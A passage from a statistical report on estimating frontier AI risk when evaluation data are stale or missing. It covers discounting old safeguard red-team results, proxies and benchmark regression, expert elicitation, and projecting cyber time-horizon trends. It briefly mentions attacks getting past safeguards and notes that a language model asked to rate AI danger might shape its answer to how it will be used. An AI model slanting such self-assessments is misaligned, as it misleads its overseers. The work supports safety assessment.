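The same clean record can therefore support a bound of 1% or 17%, depending on how much of it the assessor still counts. Both bounds also assume that the tests were independent. If the 300 attacks were mostly variations on ten ideas, the record was weaker evidence than it seemed, even when it was new.

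### Choosing the weight

Without new data, the assessor has to judge how much weight to give the old results. The easiest way is to estimate how many fresh tests of the current system would be worth as much as the 300 old ones. If the answer is about 75, the weight is 75/300, or 0.25. If a developer has run the same test on successive versions, those results can inform the estimate. A high weight is reasonable if the results have barely changed from one version to the next, but not if they have varied widely.

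Another option is to let the weight fall with time. Srivastava and Sah suggest that confidence in a decision decays exponentially as its evidence ages, at a rate that depends on the system:

Conf(*t*) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀))

Conf₀ is the confidence at time *t*₀, when the evidence was new, and λ is the decay rate. They expect evidence about a simple, stable classifier to last for years, and evidence about an AI agent in a changing market to last perhaps only weeks. They therefore argue that developers should schedule new assessments according to the measured rate of decay rather than at fixed intervals.

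An assessor could apply the same curve to the discount weight. With a half-life of three months, the 300 tests would count as 75 after six months, and the upper bound would be 3.9%. After about 13 months, the weight would fall to 0.05 and the bound would rise to 17%. The power prior also handles very old evidence better than the confidence formula. As the weight approaches zero, the assessor's estimate returns to the prior, whereas in the formula confidence falls to zero. Srivastava and Sah state elsewhere that confidence should return to what it would be with no evidence, as it does with the power prior.

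But nobody has measured a half-life of three months for safeguard tests, and Srivastava and Sah call their curve illustrative. They also note that decay often comes in jumps, which fits the AI cases better. OpenAI's earlier tests lost much of their value when the company started using a model that could work for far longer, and a smooth curve would have gotten the timing of that loss wrong. An assessor should probably lower the weight sharply when a trigger occurs and use a curve, if at all, for the slower changes between triggers.

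Often the exact weight does not matter. Suppose the developer can accept a failure rate of up to 2%. The upper bound stays below 2% if the weight is at least 0.49, which makes the old tests worth about 148 new ones. An assessor who is confident that they are worth at least 200 new tests, or at most 50, does not need a more precise estimate. If the plausible range includes 148, the old evidence cannot settle the decision, and the assessor should report this instead of choosing a weight that appears to settle it.

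Adaptive versions of the power prior estimate the weight from the data. Some choose the weight under which the old data best predict the new, while others put a prior on the weight and average over it. Suppose two of 20 new attacks got past the safeguards in the example. These results would be about 41 times as probable under a weight of 0.05 as under a weight of 1, so the method would discard most of the old record. If all 20 attacks had failed, the new results would favour a weight of 1 by only about 2 to 1.

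All of these versions need new data. In a complete gap there are none, so the assessor's assumptions determine the weight. A small amount of new data may not help much in choosing the weight either. For example, the later Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That result is only about 1.2 times as probable if the assessor ignores the earlier result of 3 in 10 as it is if the assessor counts the earlier result in full.

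### Why discounting does not correct for rising ability

The power prior's main flaw is that it makes an estimate less certain without moving it in the direction of the change. After the first Mythos test, an assessor with a uniform prior would put the most likely success rate at 30%. It stays at 30% for any weight above zero, because discounting shrinks successes and failures in the same proportion. The average of the distribution moves towards 50% as the weight falls, but only because 50% is the average of the uniform prior. With a prior centred on 10%, discounting would have lowered the average while the model was probably improving.

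Giving old tests less weight doesn't change the most likely failure rate, which is more dangerous when those tests found no failures. Suppose attackers have since discovered a method that gets past the safeguards 10% of the time. An assessor who gives the 300 old tests a weight of 0.25 would put the chance of a failure rate that high at about 1 in 3,000. A weight of 0.05 would raise that chance to 19%, but the most likely failure rate would still be zero. Lowering the weight is right when the assessor doesn't know how a system has changed. If the assessor has good reason to think that abilities have risen, they need to change the estimate itself by projecting from the trend.

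### Why evidence of ability lasts longer

When a model completes a task, the result proves that those weights, with those tools, could do it. An assessor can normally keep that result after more training, better agent software or a larger computing budget, because these changes usually add to what a model can do. But if a test failed to find an ability, any of these changes can overturn the result, as can a better attempt with the same model.

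The earlier Mythos checkpoint's 3 successes showed that the model could complete the attack, and this was still true a month later. Its 7 failures might have suggested that the model would usually fail, but the later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. A single discount weight would have reduced the value of the successes and the failures equally.

OpenAI treats a one-time test of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound, partly because agent software and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes a similar view of good behaviour, cautioning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". An assessor without fresh data should therefore usually keep the weight on a demonstrated capability close to 1, but reduce the weight on a failure to find one after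 every relevant change.

A past success on a test does not always show that a model has an ability now. Developers can train an ability out of a model, sometimes by accident, and a model that succeeded because it had seen the answers never had the ability. Safeguards are the largest exception, because a successful attack stops being evidence of a weakness once the developer fixes it. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found. Until someone outside the company verifies those patches, an assessor cannot assume that the old attacks still work, and the only evidence that they fail is OpenAI's own statement.

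## Using indirect evidence and expert judgement in place of tests

When an old test result has become weak evidence, the assessor needs a proxy, a quantity they can still observe and use to estimate one they can't. If the missing result is a cyber test of an unreleased model, the closest substitute is the same test on a closely related model. Public benchmark scores, logs of the model's use, incident reports and indices that combine many benchmarks are less direct evidence. The last resort is expert judgement.

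### Results from sibling models

A sibling is a model from the same developer, built in much the same way. If someone has tested a sibling with its filters off, the result concerns the ability in question. As with older results, a success is more informative than a failure.

Models from the same developer can perform differently even when their names are similar. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares the scores of 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Based on the overall pattern between the two scores, Claude Opus 4.6 did about 3 points better on the science questions than its coding score would predict, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 13 points worse. An assessor who expected Sonnet to depart from the pattern as Opus did would have overestimated its science score by more than 16 points.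 Results can also differ when the weights are identical. GPT-5.4 gained almost 8 points relative to the pattern when it was given more computing power to answer the questions.

Sharing a developer may also matter less than having similar scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a system that predicts missing scores from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its predictions got worse when they hid the models whose results most resembled the target's. Hiding every other model from the target's developer caused no clear loss of accuracy, though one of their two measures only just missed the cut-off for a clear loss. An assessor choosing a sibling model should therefore look for similar scores, tools and computing budgets before considering its developer.

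### Predicting a missing score from the ones that exist

The usual way to estimate a missing benchmark score is regression. The assessor takes models that have scores on both benchmarks, fits a line through them, and reads off the value for the model that has only one. Amin's line is

predicted GPQA score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench score

A model that scores 70 on SWE-bench would be expected to score about 82 on GPQA. There are two ways to put an interval around that 82, and they answer different questions. The interval around the fitted line covers the average GPQA score of all models that score 70 on SWE-bench. The prediction interval covers the score of one new model. If *n* is the number of models and *s* is the typical distance of a model from the line, the standard errors near the middle of the data are

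average of all such models: *s* / √*n*

one new model: *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Amin's residual standard deviation (*s*) is 8.2 points across 34 models (*n*), so the standard error is 1.4 points for the line and 8.3 points for a prediction about a single model. The 95% interval around the line is about ±3 points, and Amin gives the prediction interval as ±16.2 points. With thousands of models, the interval around the line would shrink almost to nothing, but the prediction interval would never fall much below ±16 points, because individual models would still scatter around the line.

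The assessor is asking about one model, so the prediction interval is the one to report. Suppose a GPQA score of 90 would trigger stronger safeguards. The prediction interval runs from 66 to 99, and the chance of a score of 90 or more is about 18%. The interval around the line runs only from 79 to 85, so reporting it instead would make a score of 90 seem ruled out.

Even this is optimistic if the new model is unlike the ones used to fit the line. When Amin left out one company at a time and predicted its models from everyone else's, the average error was 9.2 points, whereas an *s* of 8.2 would normally imply about 6.5. The error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. A straight line is also unreliable near the top of the scale. For a model with a coding score of 85, the upper end of the interval is 106 out of 100. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each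 other on SWE-bench but 9.1 points apart on GPQA, so their coding scores were too close together to distinguish them. Amin also bases a speculative theory of capability transitions on this line, and most of the scores come from the developers themselves, so the regression is useful mainly as an illustration.

Predictions of missing benchmark scores improve when more scores are known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first stretch the percentage scale near 0 and 100, which avoids predictions below 0 or above 100. They then start from the overall average, adjust it for the model's strength and the benchmark's difficulty, and add a correction based on two patterns learned from the rest of the table of scores. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points.

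A median error gives little information about the largest errors. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a median of 4.6 points would imply a 95% interval of about ±13 points, and the true interval is probably wider because the system makes some very large errors. The figures reported for newly released models overstate the system's accuracy. With ten known scores per model, the reported median error is 2.57 points, but this counts the ten known scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 30 scores, only a quarter of the real predictions would have errors below a median calculated this way.

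The more serious problem is that they hid published scores at random, while in practice whether a score is missing often depends on the score itself. If a developer withholds a cyber result because it is unusually high, a system trained on published results will tend to predict too low a score, and the 4.6-point error does not apply. The predictions are also most accurate when many models have been tested on the same benchmark and their scores correlate closely with those on another benchmark, but few tests of dangerous abilities have that much public data.

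### General capability indices

A general index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It is useful when a new model has only a few public scores, or when two models have taken different tests.

There is good evidence that a single number can summarise much of a model's benchmark performance. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 in which 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve of its main benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then hid each of the four benchmarks of paid or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the rest. Several factors predicted the hidden scores better than one general factor, but the gain was only about 4% of the variance in scores, and it reversed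 under a different family of prediction methods.

The index may be least informative about the abilities a safety assessor is examining. The second pattern that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found separates benchmarks by subject, and CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, is among the five at one extreme. A safety benchmark is among the five most weakly tied to general capability. They also cite a 2025 analysis of Epoch's index by Greg Burnham, who split scores into general capability and a remainder that depends on the developer, which he called "claudiness". A developer that trains a model heavily on security work could therefore raise the model's cyber abilities well above the level predicted from its index value.

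An index is also a poor guide to what a model tends to do or how well its safeguards hold, since neither necessarily improves with capability. It partly reflects how new the model is, as release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. An index is therefore more helpful for projecting a trend than for judging whether one model departs from it.

### Logs and incident reports

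Logs can prove that a model has an ability, as Anthropic's transcripts did when they showed Claude breaking into real systems. They also record long, messy work that tests leave out. But they only cover what people asked the model to do. Suppose one public session in a million involves a serious attempt at a cyberattack. A log of 100,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of containing no attempts, so finding none would be almost no evidence that the model could not carry one out. In the public product, filters would also have blocked many attempts.

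Unlike benchmarks, incident reports show that harm has happened outside the laboratory. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the weaknesses of these reports. Developers may publicise favourable cases and leave out failures. Reports often establish that an attack took place without recording which tools the attacker used, and public databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Estimates of the damage also vary widely.

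To estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime, an assessor needs to know what criminals achieve without it. This baseline is getting harder to establish as more criminals use AI in ways nobody can see, and Jackson and colleagues expect that experiments with recruited participants may be the only way to measure it. A rise in reported attacks could mean that models have become more dangerous, that more criminals have started using them, or that victims are reporting more attacks.

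### Counting the same evidence twice

An assessor with a sibling's result, three benchmark scores and an index value may feel well supplied. But the index may include the three benchmarks, and all five may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose two proxies each estimate the missing value with a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of the two has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the errors correlate at 0.8, it is

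√[(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 4] = 0.95

The second proxy adds almost nothing. For *n* such proxies with error correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is √[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*].

| Proxies averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

Adding more of these proxies would never bring the figure below 0.89. Wrongly treating the proxies as independent matters most near a threshold. If two proxies put a model 1.5 units below the threshold on average, an assessor who makes this mistake would estimate a 1.7% chance that the model has crossed it. The correct estimate is 5.7%, assuming no other information.

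The formula uses the correlation between the errors, which an assessor cannot calculate from a leaderboard. Zhu's 0.79 is a correlation between scores. Benchmark scores can agree because the benchmarks all measure the ability the assessor cares about or because they share a flaw, such as answers that leaked into training data, and the assessor cannot tell which from the scores alone.

When benchmarks are strongly correlated, the first known score helps predict a missing one much more than additional scores do. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a way to predict a missing score using only the benchmarks' averages and correlations. If every pair correlated at 0.79, one known score would reduce the standard deviation of the missing score from 1 to 0.61. Ten more known scores would reduce it only to 0.48.

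Ignoring correlation can also make a risk look too small when a risk model breaks an attack into steps and multiplies their probabilities, as many do. If there is a 10% chance that an AI model can write the malware and a 10% chance that it can evade detection, the chance that it can do both is 1% if the two are independent. But an AI model good at one is probably good at the other, and if the same underlying ability governs both, the chance is close to 10%. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence. This is partly because accounting for correlation is laborious, since a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to consider.

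### How much independent evidence there is

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, including 62 selected systems (27 closed and 35 with openly available weights), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections.

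Costa wanted to relate a model's training compute to its METR time horizon, but only seven of the 62 systems had public figures for both. All 35 open systems had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026. An assessor using compute as a proxy for a new closed model's time horizon would have data from only seven older systems and no compute figure for the new one.

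The second problem is that benchmarks change. Costa compared the seven systems measured on both METR's Time Horizon 1.0 and its successor, 1.1. If the new version had raised or lowered every horizon by the same percentage, the slope of new horizons against old on logarithmic scales would be 1. The estimated slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, an eightfold difference between two models' horizons on the old version would become about a twelvefold difference on the new one. Joining the two series with a single correction factor would therefore distort the differences between models.

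Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope reliably. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems. The choice of scale can also change the result. For six systems with scores on both MMLU, a knowledge test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.976 on a scale that stretches the extremes and 1.312 on plain percentages.

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from one source, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 substantive results (73.2%). By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. The 52 results appear to be two figures for each of 26 models, the time horizons at 50% and 80% success, so they represent fewer than 52 separate measurements.

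Costa's sample favoured systems with the data needed for the original forecast, which partly explains the concentration. A full survey of AI evaluations would probably show less of it. The seven overlapping systems are harder to explain this way, although developers know their own training compute and could make the comparison privately.

### Asking experts in a structured way

When the proxies run out, somebody has to make a judgement. Structured expert elicitation is a set of rules for collecting judgements so that others can examine them. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which uses repeated rounds of anonymous estimates. Several recent AI studies use a variant called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The steps are:

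1. The organiser defines a quantity precisely enough that everyone would agree on the answer if they could see it. "Is the model dangerous at hacking?" fails this test. "What is the chance that it completes a given attack in at least one of ten attempts, with filters off?" passes.
2. Every expert receives the same evidence, including old test results, the proxies and their known faults.
3. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two ends. They write down their reasons.
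4. The group discusses the largest disagreements. Often two experts have read the question differently, or one knows something the others don't.
5. Everyone makes a second private estimate. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes clear, nobody has to change their mind and the group does not have to agree.
6. The organiser combines the estimates, either giving everyone equal weight or giving more to those who did better on test questions.

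Experts give their private estimates first because people tend to follow a confident colleague. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that asking experts to state their confidence in the range also helps with overconfidence.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces performance weighting to Cooke (1991). In Cooke's method, experts also answer questions to which the organiser already knows the answers. For each one they give a value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the range, nine in its lower half, nine in its upper half and one above it. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of answers that actually fall in each of the four parts and *p*ᵢ the expected share. The organiser calculates

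2 × 20 × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

and finds the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets 0.62. One with 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges missed half the answers, gets about 0.0001 and in effect drops out. The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert cannot win by giving ranges that cover everything.

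The method depends on test questions that call for the same skill as the question being forecast. These are scarce in AI because few questions about severe harm have known answers. The organiser can ask about benchmark results that developers will publish within weeks, which at least tests whether the panel understands how fast models improve. If the organiser cannot find good test questions, weighting the experts equally is safer than weighting them by their answers to irrelevant questions.

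### What elicitation has produced so far

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an early trial in which organisers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical language model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The experts estimated the chance that a cybercrime group with access to that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating this with harder tasks produced a rough conversion from benchmark results to real-world probabilities.

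A conversion like this is useful during a data gap because experts can estimate the risk at each possible score before the actual score is known. Suppose regression gives a 30% chance that the missing score is low, 50% that it is middling and 20% that it is high, and the experts put the chance of successful malware at 5%, 10% and 30% respectively. The overall estimate, weighted by the chance of each score, is 12.5%. An assessor who used only the middling score would have estimated 10%, leaving out the greater risk at a high score.

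The later cyber study applied the approach to whole attacks, which took much more work. One model, of a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses, had ten risk factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability. Every expert therefore had to make 50 judgements, each with four numbers and a written reason, which is a lot to do carefully.

Because of this cost, researchers have tried using language models as the experts. Jackson and colleagues call it promising that the models' estimates correlate closely with people's, but this does not show that the estimates are accurate. Estimates that were always double people's would still correlate perfectly with them. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict benchmark scores, its median error was 3.5 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 when it could not, so some of its skill may have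 come from reputation or memorised results. Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also circular, especially if it can infer how its answer will be used.

Human panels also have little track record on the questions that matter here. Participants in the workshop thought that some superforecasters, generalists with a history of accurate predictions, might match specialists on certain questions. It is still unclear whether they can judge how much a given ability helps an attacker. ForecastBench, a project that compares forecasts by people and AI systems, has not yet covered such technical questions. The catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, so nobody can check estimates of them against outcomes.

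A panel can also count the same evidence more than once, as when ten experts have all read the same METR chart. If their errors correlate at 0.8, together they provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts, however closely they agree. Collecting their estimates privately stops them from copying one another but cannot correct for a misleading chart that they all believe.

All this strengthens the objection that elicitation uses opinion to hide the lack of a measurement. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a way of compensating for poor evaluations, and they warn against relying on it too heavily. An elicited figure of 12.5% looks like a measurement, and having one could make it easier for a developer to go on without running the tests.

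The reply is that even if no panel meets, an official or an executive will still decide whether the model is safe enough, probably on a private hunch. A panel produces a range of estimates and a set of reasons that others can criticize, and strong disagreement among its members is a useful warning. This seems right for the immediate decision. However, it does not address the worry about incentives, and the argument gets weaker the longer the gap in evaluation data lasts, because experts also need recent data to judge well.

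An assessor can at least avoid making the opinion look like a measurement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) recommends using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is little historical data, and writing down the assumptions. By that standard, the 12.5% would become "probably between 3% and 30%", followed by the name of the missing test that would narrow that range most.

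## Projecting forward from the last measurement and widening the uncertainty

To project forward from an old test result, the assessor adds the growth expected since then to the last measurement, and widens the interval because growth may have been faster or slower than expected. Discounting the old result also makes the estimate less certain, but it leaves the central estimate unchanged even when everybody agrees that models have improved.

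### How the projection works

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so the arithmetic is easiest on a scale where each step is a doubling. Let *x* be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in hours. An 8-hour horizon is then 3, a 16-hour horizon is 4, and steady exponential growth plots as a straight line. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because its data show no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

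The projection for *t* months after the last test is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *g* × *t* + *J*(*t*)

where *x*₀ is the value at the last test and *g* is the growth in doublings a month, which statisticians call the drift. *J*(*t*) is the sum of random monthly jumps, which are as likely to go down as up. The jumps are there because progress is lumpy: a new training method can put a model well above the line, and a disappointing training run can leave a developer below it for months.

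The assessor knows none of these three quantities exactly. If their errors are independent, the variances add up:

Var[*x*(*t*)] = σ_m² + *t*² × σ_g² + *t* × σ_J²

The measurement variance σ_m² comes from the last test, and it stays the same however long the gap lasts.

The trend variance σ_g² measures how wrong the estimated growth rate might be. If true growth is 0.06 doublings a month faster than the assessor thinks, the projection is 0.06 doublings too low after one month and 0.48 too low after eight. Because the same error repeats every month, the total error grows in proportion to *t*, and the variance, which averages the squared error, grows in proportion to *t*².

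The jump variance σ_J² is multiplied only by *t*, because separate jumps partly cancel out. Jumps contribute more uncertainty than the trend over a short gap and less over a long one.

Treating the errors in the last measurement and the growth rate as independent is a slight simplification, because the last test usually helped to fit the trend. If that test's result was too high, the projection starts too high and also climbs too steeply. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance gains the term 2*t*ρσ_mσ_g.

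### A worked case

Suppose a developer last measured its best model's 50% time horizon on cyber tasks at 8 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The developer then went eight months without testing while it continued training. Its rules require stronger safeguards once the horizon reaches 64 hours. The assessor estimates growth at 0.25 doublings a month, or one doubling every four months, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the jump variance at 0.05 a month.

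After eight months the expected growth is 8 × 0.25 = 2 doublings, which takes the median from 8 hours to 32. The variance is

0.5² + 8² × 0.06² + 8 × 0.05 = 0.25 + 0.23 + 0.40 = 0.88

and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.94 doublings. The 95% interval reaches 1.96 × 0.94 = 1.84 doublings either side of the median, a factor of about 3.6, so it runs from 9 to 114 hours. The threshold is one doubling above the median, or 1.07 standard deviations, and a normal distribution puts 14% of its probability beyond that point.

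| Months since the last test | Median horizon | 95% interval | Chance of being past 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 4 to 16 hours | about 1 in a billion |
| 4 | 16 hours | 6 to 42 hours | 0.25% |
| 8 | 32 hours | 9 to 114 hours | 14% |
| 12 | 64 hours | 13 to 314 hours | 50% |

An assessor who used carry-forward would still be using the top row after eight months, and would put the chance at one in a billion. A figure like that isn't credible for an AI system. It comes from treating the error in the old test as the only thing that could be wrong.

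Moving the median and widening the interval both matter. Moving the median to 32 hours but keeping the old standard deviation of 0.5 would give a 2.3% chance, while widening the interval but leaving the median at 8 hours would give 0.07%. The chance also rises much faster in the second four months, from 1 in 400 after four months to 1 in 7 after eight, so an assessor who judged the gap harmless at four months should not assume it still is at eight.

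A normal distribution is too confident about rare events. A jump variance of 0.05 means that a typical month departs from the trend by 0.22 doublings, and a sudden gain of 1.5 doublings (a factor of 2.8) would be almost seven times that, which the projection treats as practically impossible. The assessor can add it by hand. If such a jump has happened, the median is 90 hours and the chance of being past the threshold is 70%. With a 15% chance that it has happened, the total is

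0.85 × 14% + 0.15 × 70% = 23%

The 15% is a judgement. At 5% the total would be 17%, and at 30% it would be 31%.

### Where the uncertainty in the inputs comes from

The standard deviation of 0.5 doublings matches experience with tests that are not near their ceiling. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling either way at 95% confidence. The error bars widen as fewer tasks remain that models fail. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

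Some measurement errors also bias results in a known direction. For most of its long tasks, METR estimates how long humans take instead of measuring it. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are probably too long, which makes the models that complete those tasks look more capable than they are. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this could reduce frontier time horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

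*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in human times to METR's calculation. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%, which would raise the chance in the worked case only from 14% to 15%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between individual people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and the chance could then be anywhere from 1% to 58%. That range applies if the threshold means 64 hours of real skilled work. If the developer set the threshold on the scale of the same test, the error would shift the model's horizon and the threshold together and mostly cancel, which makes such a threshold much easier to project towards.

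METR's doubling times show how much the trend depends on where the line starts. The estimates date from January 2026, when METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks. The last column shows the result of the worked case at each rate, with everything else unchanged.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Doublings a month | Chance of being past 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 0.15 | 3% |
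| 2023 | 130.8 days | 0.23 | 11% |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 0.34 | 39% |

All three rates are defensible readings of one organisation's data. Their standard deviation is about 0.09 doublings a month, and using that instead of 0.06 would raise the worked case from 14% to 18%. The usual statistical interval around a single fitted line is much narrower. For models since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.024 doublings a month. That interval is calculated on the assumption that one straight line describes the whole period, which the rates from other start dates put in doubt.

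The spread between start dates is still only a rough measure, because the same recent models appear in all three fits. The rates also rise with each later start date, which looks more like acceleration than scatter. An assessor who averages them is in effect assuming that the recent speed-up will partly reverse. Hacking horizons show the same pattern. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research found them doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

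A trend can change without any new models. When METR revised its tasks, its doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57% while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. This is reassuring about the human times, but the variations did not cover the choice of tasks or start date.

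Jump variance is the hardest input to estimate. The natural method is to measure how far successive frontier models fall from the fitted line and subtract the scatter expected from measurement error. METR's revised series has 11 models that set a new record. Even without measurement error, the true variance could be anywhere from half to three times an estimate based on 11 points. In the worked case, that range would put the chance between about 11% and 22%.

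### How projections have fared

The clearest test comes from the UK's AISI, which fits the same kind of curve to the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, the figure the UK government gave when announcing the institute's first public report. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it tested later, each substantially exceeded both trends.

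The worked case would have given a 2% chance of crossing the threshold with the eight-month doubling time and an 8% chance with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Both estimates would have been too low if growth then sped up further, as it seems to have done.

To check how much its February estimate depended on any one model, AISI left out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was sensible, but a reader could easily mistake that range for a forecast range, though AISI calls the curve "not a future prediction". The range measures how consistent the existing data points are, and they can be very consistent just before the trend changes.

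It is uncertain how far the two models exceeded the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across models, so the results understate what recent models can do. AISI did not know whether the two results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

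METR's projections were also too low. Its original study found a doubling time of about seven months, which implies 2.4-fold growth over nine months. In the nine months after publication, horizons grew about sixfold.

A third case is the speed of progress. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and viewing internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Few people had projected this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

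The finding is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index used for the finding covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain. But even a smaller acceleration would make a projection less accurate than a single jump would. If growth in the worked case had doubled to 0.5 a month halfway through the gap, the median would now be 64 hours and the chance of having crossed the threshold would be 50%.

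All three errors were underestimates. They come from the same two years and probably reflect the same surge, so they are weaker evidence than three independent errors would be. They still suggest that an assessor projecting through 2026 should raise the growth rate as well as widen the interval, because widening alone would leave the interval centred on a trend that is probably too slow.

### Back-testing the intervals

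An assessor can test the intervals on past data. For an eight-month gap, the assessor picks a past date, projects eight months ahead using only figures published by then, and checks whether the interval contains the later test result. Repeating this from a date eight months later gives another trial. Over many trials, 95% intervals should miss the later result about one time in 20.

METR's published seven-month doubling time predicted 1.3 doublings over nine months, but actual growth was about 2.6, an error of 1.3 doublings. The interval must allow for error in both the starting measurement and the later one. Measurement error alone gives an interval of about ±1.4 doublings, which just contains the result. Adding the trend and jump terms from the worked case widens it to ±2.2. Both intervals contain the result, so this one trial cannot show which is better.

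The horizon data go back to 2019 and allow only about ten separate eight-month windows for testing the intervals. If the intervals covered the truth 80% of the time instead of 95%, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing at most one miss in ten. Overlapping windows would add tests but little more information, because the same surge would appear in several of them.

The size of the errors is more informative than the number of misses. The assessor can divide each error by its predicted standard deviation, square the result and average over the trials. If the intervals are well judged, the average should be about 1, and with ten trials it would exceed 1.8 only 5% of the time. An average above 1.8 would therefore be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

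The trials must use the figures as they stood at the time. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones, a difference of 0.6 doublings. Anyone who projected on the old scale and scored the result on the new one would count that revision as a projection error. In its March analysis, METR hid families of tasks and predicted how the same model would do on them, which tests the shape of the success curve but not the forecast.

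Back-testing is also limited to the range that the test can measure. METR's tasks include none longer than 30 hours, so they could not confirm a horizon of 64 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure, so the most recent projections may be impossible to score.

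### Bounds that do not assume a trend

A forecaster who distrusts every fitted line can still set a lower bound, which is the least controversial kind. A demonstrated ability usually lasts, so the horizon is probably still at least about 8 hours.

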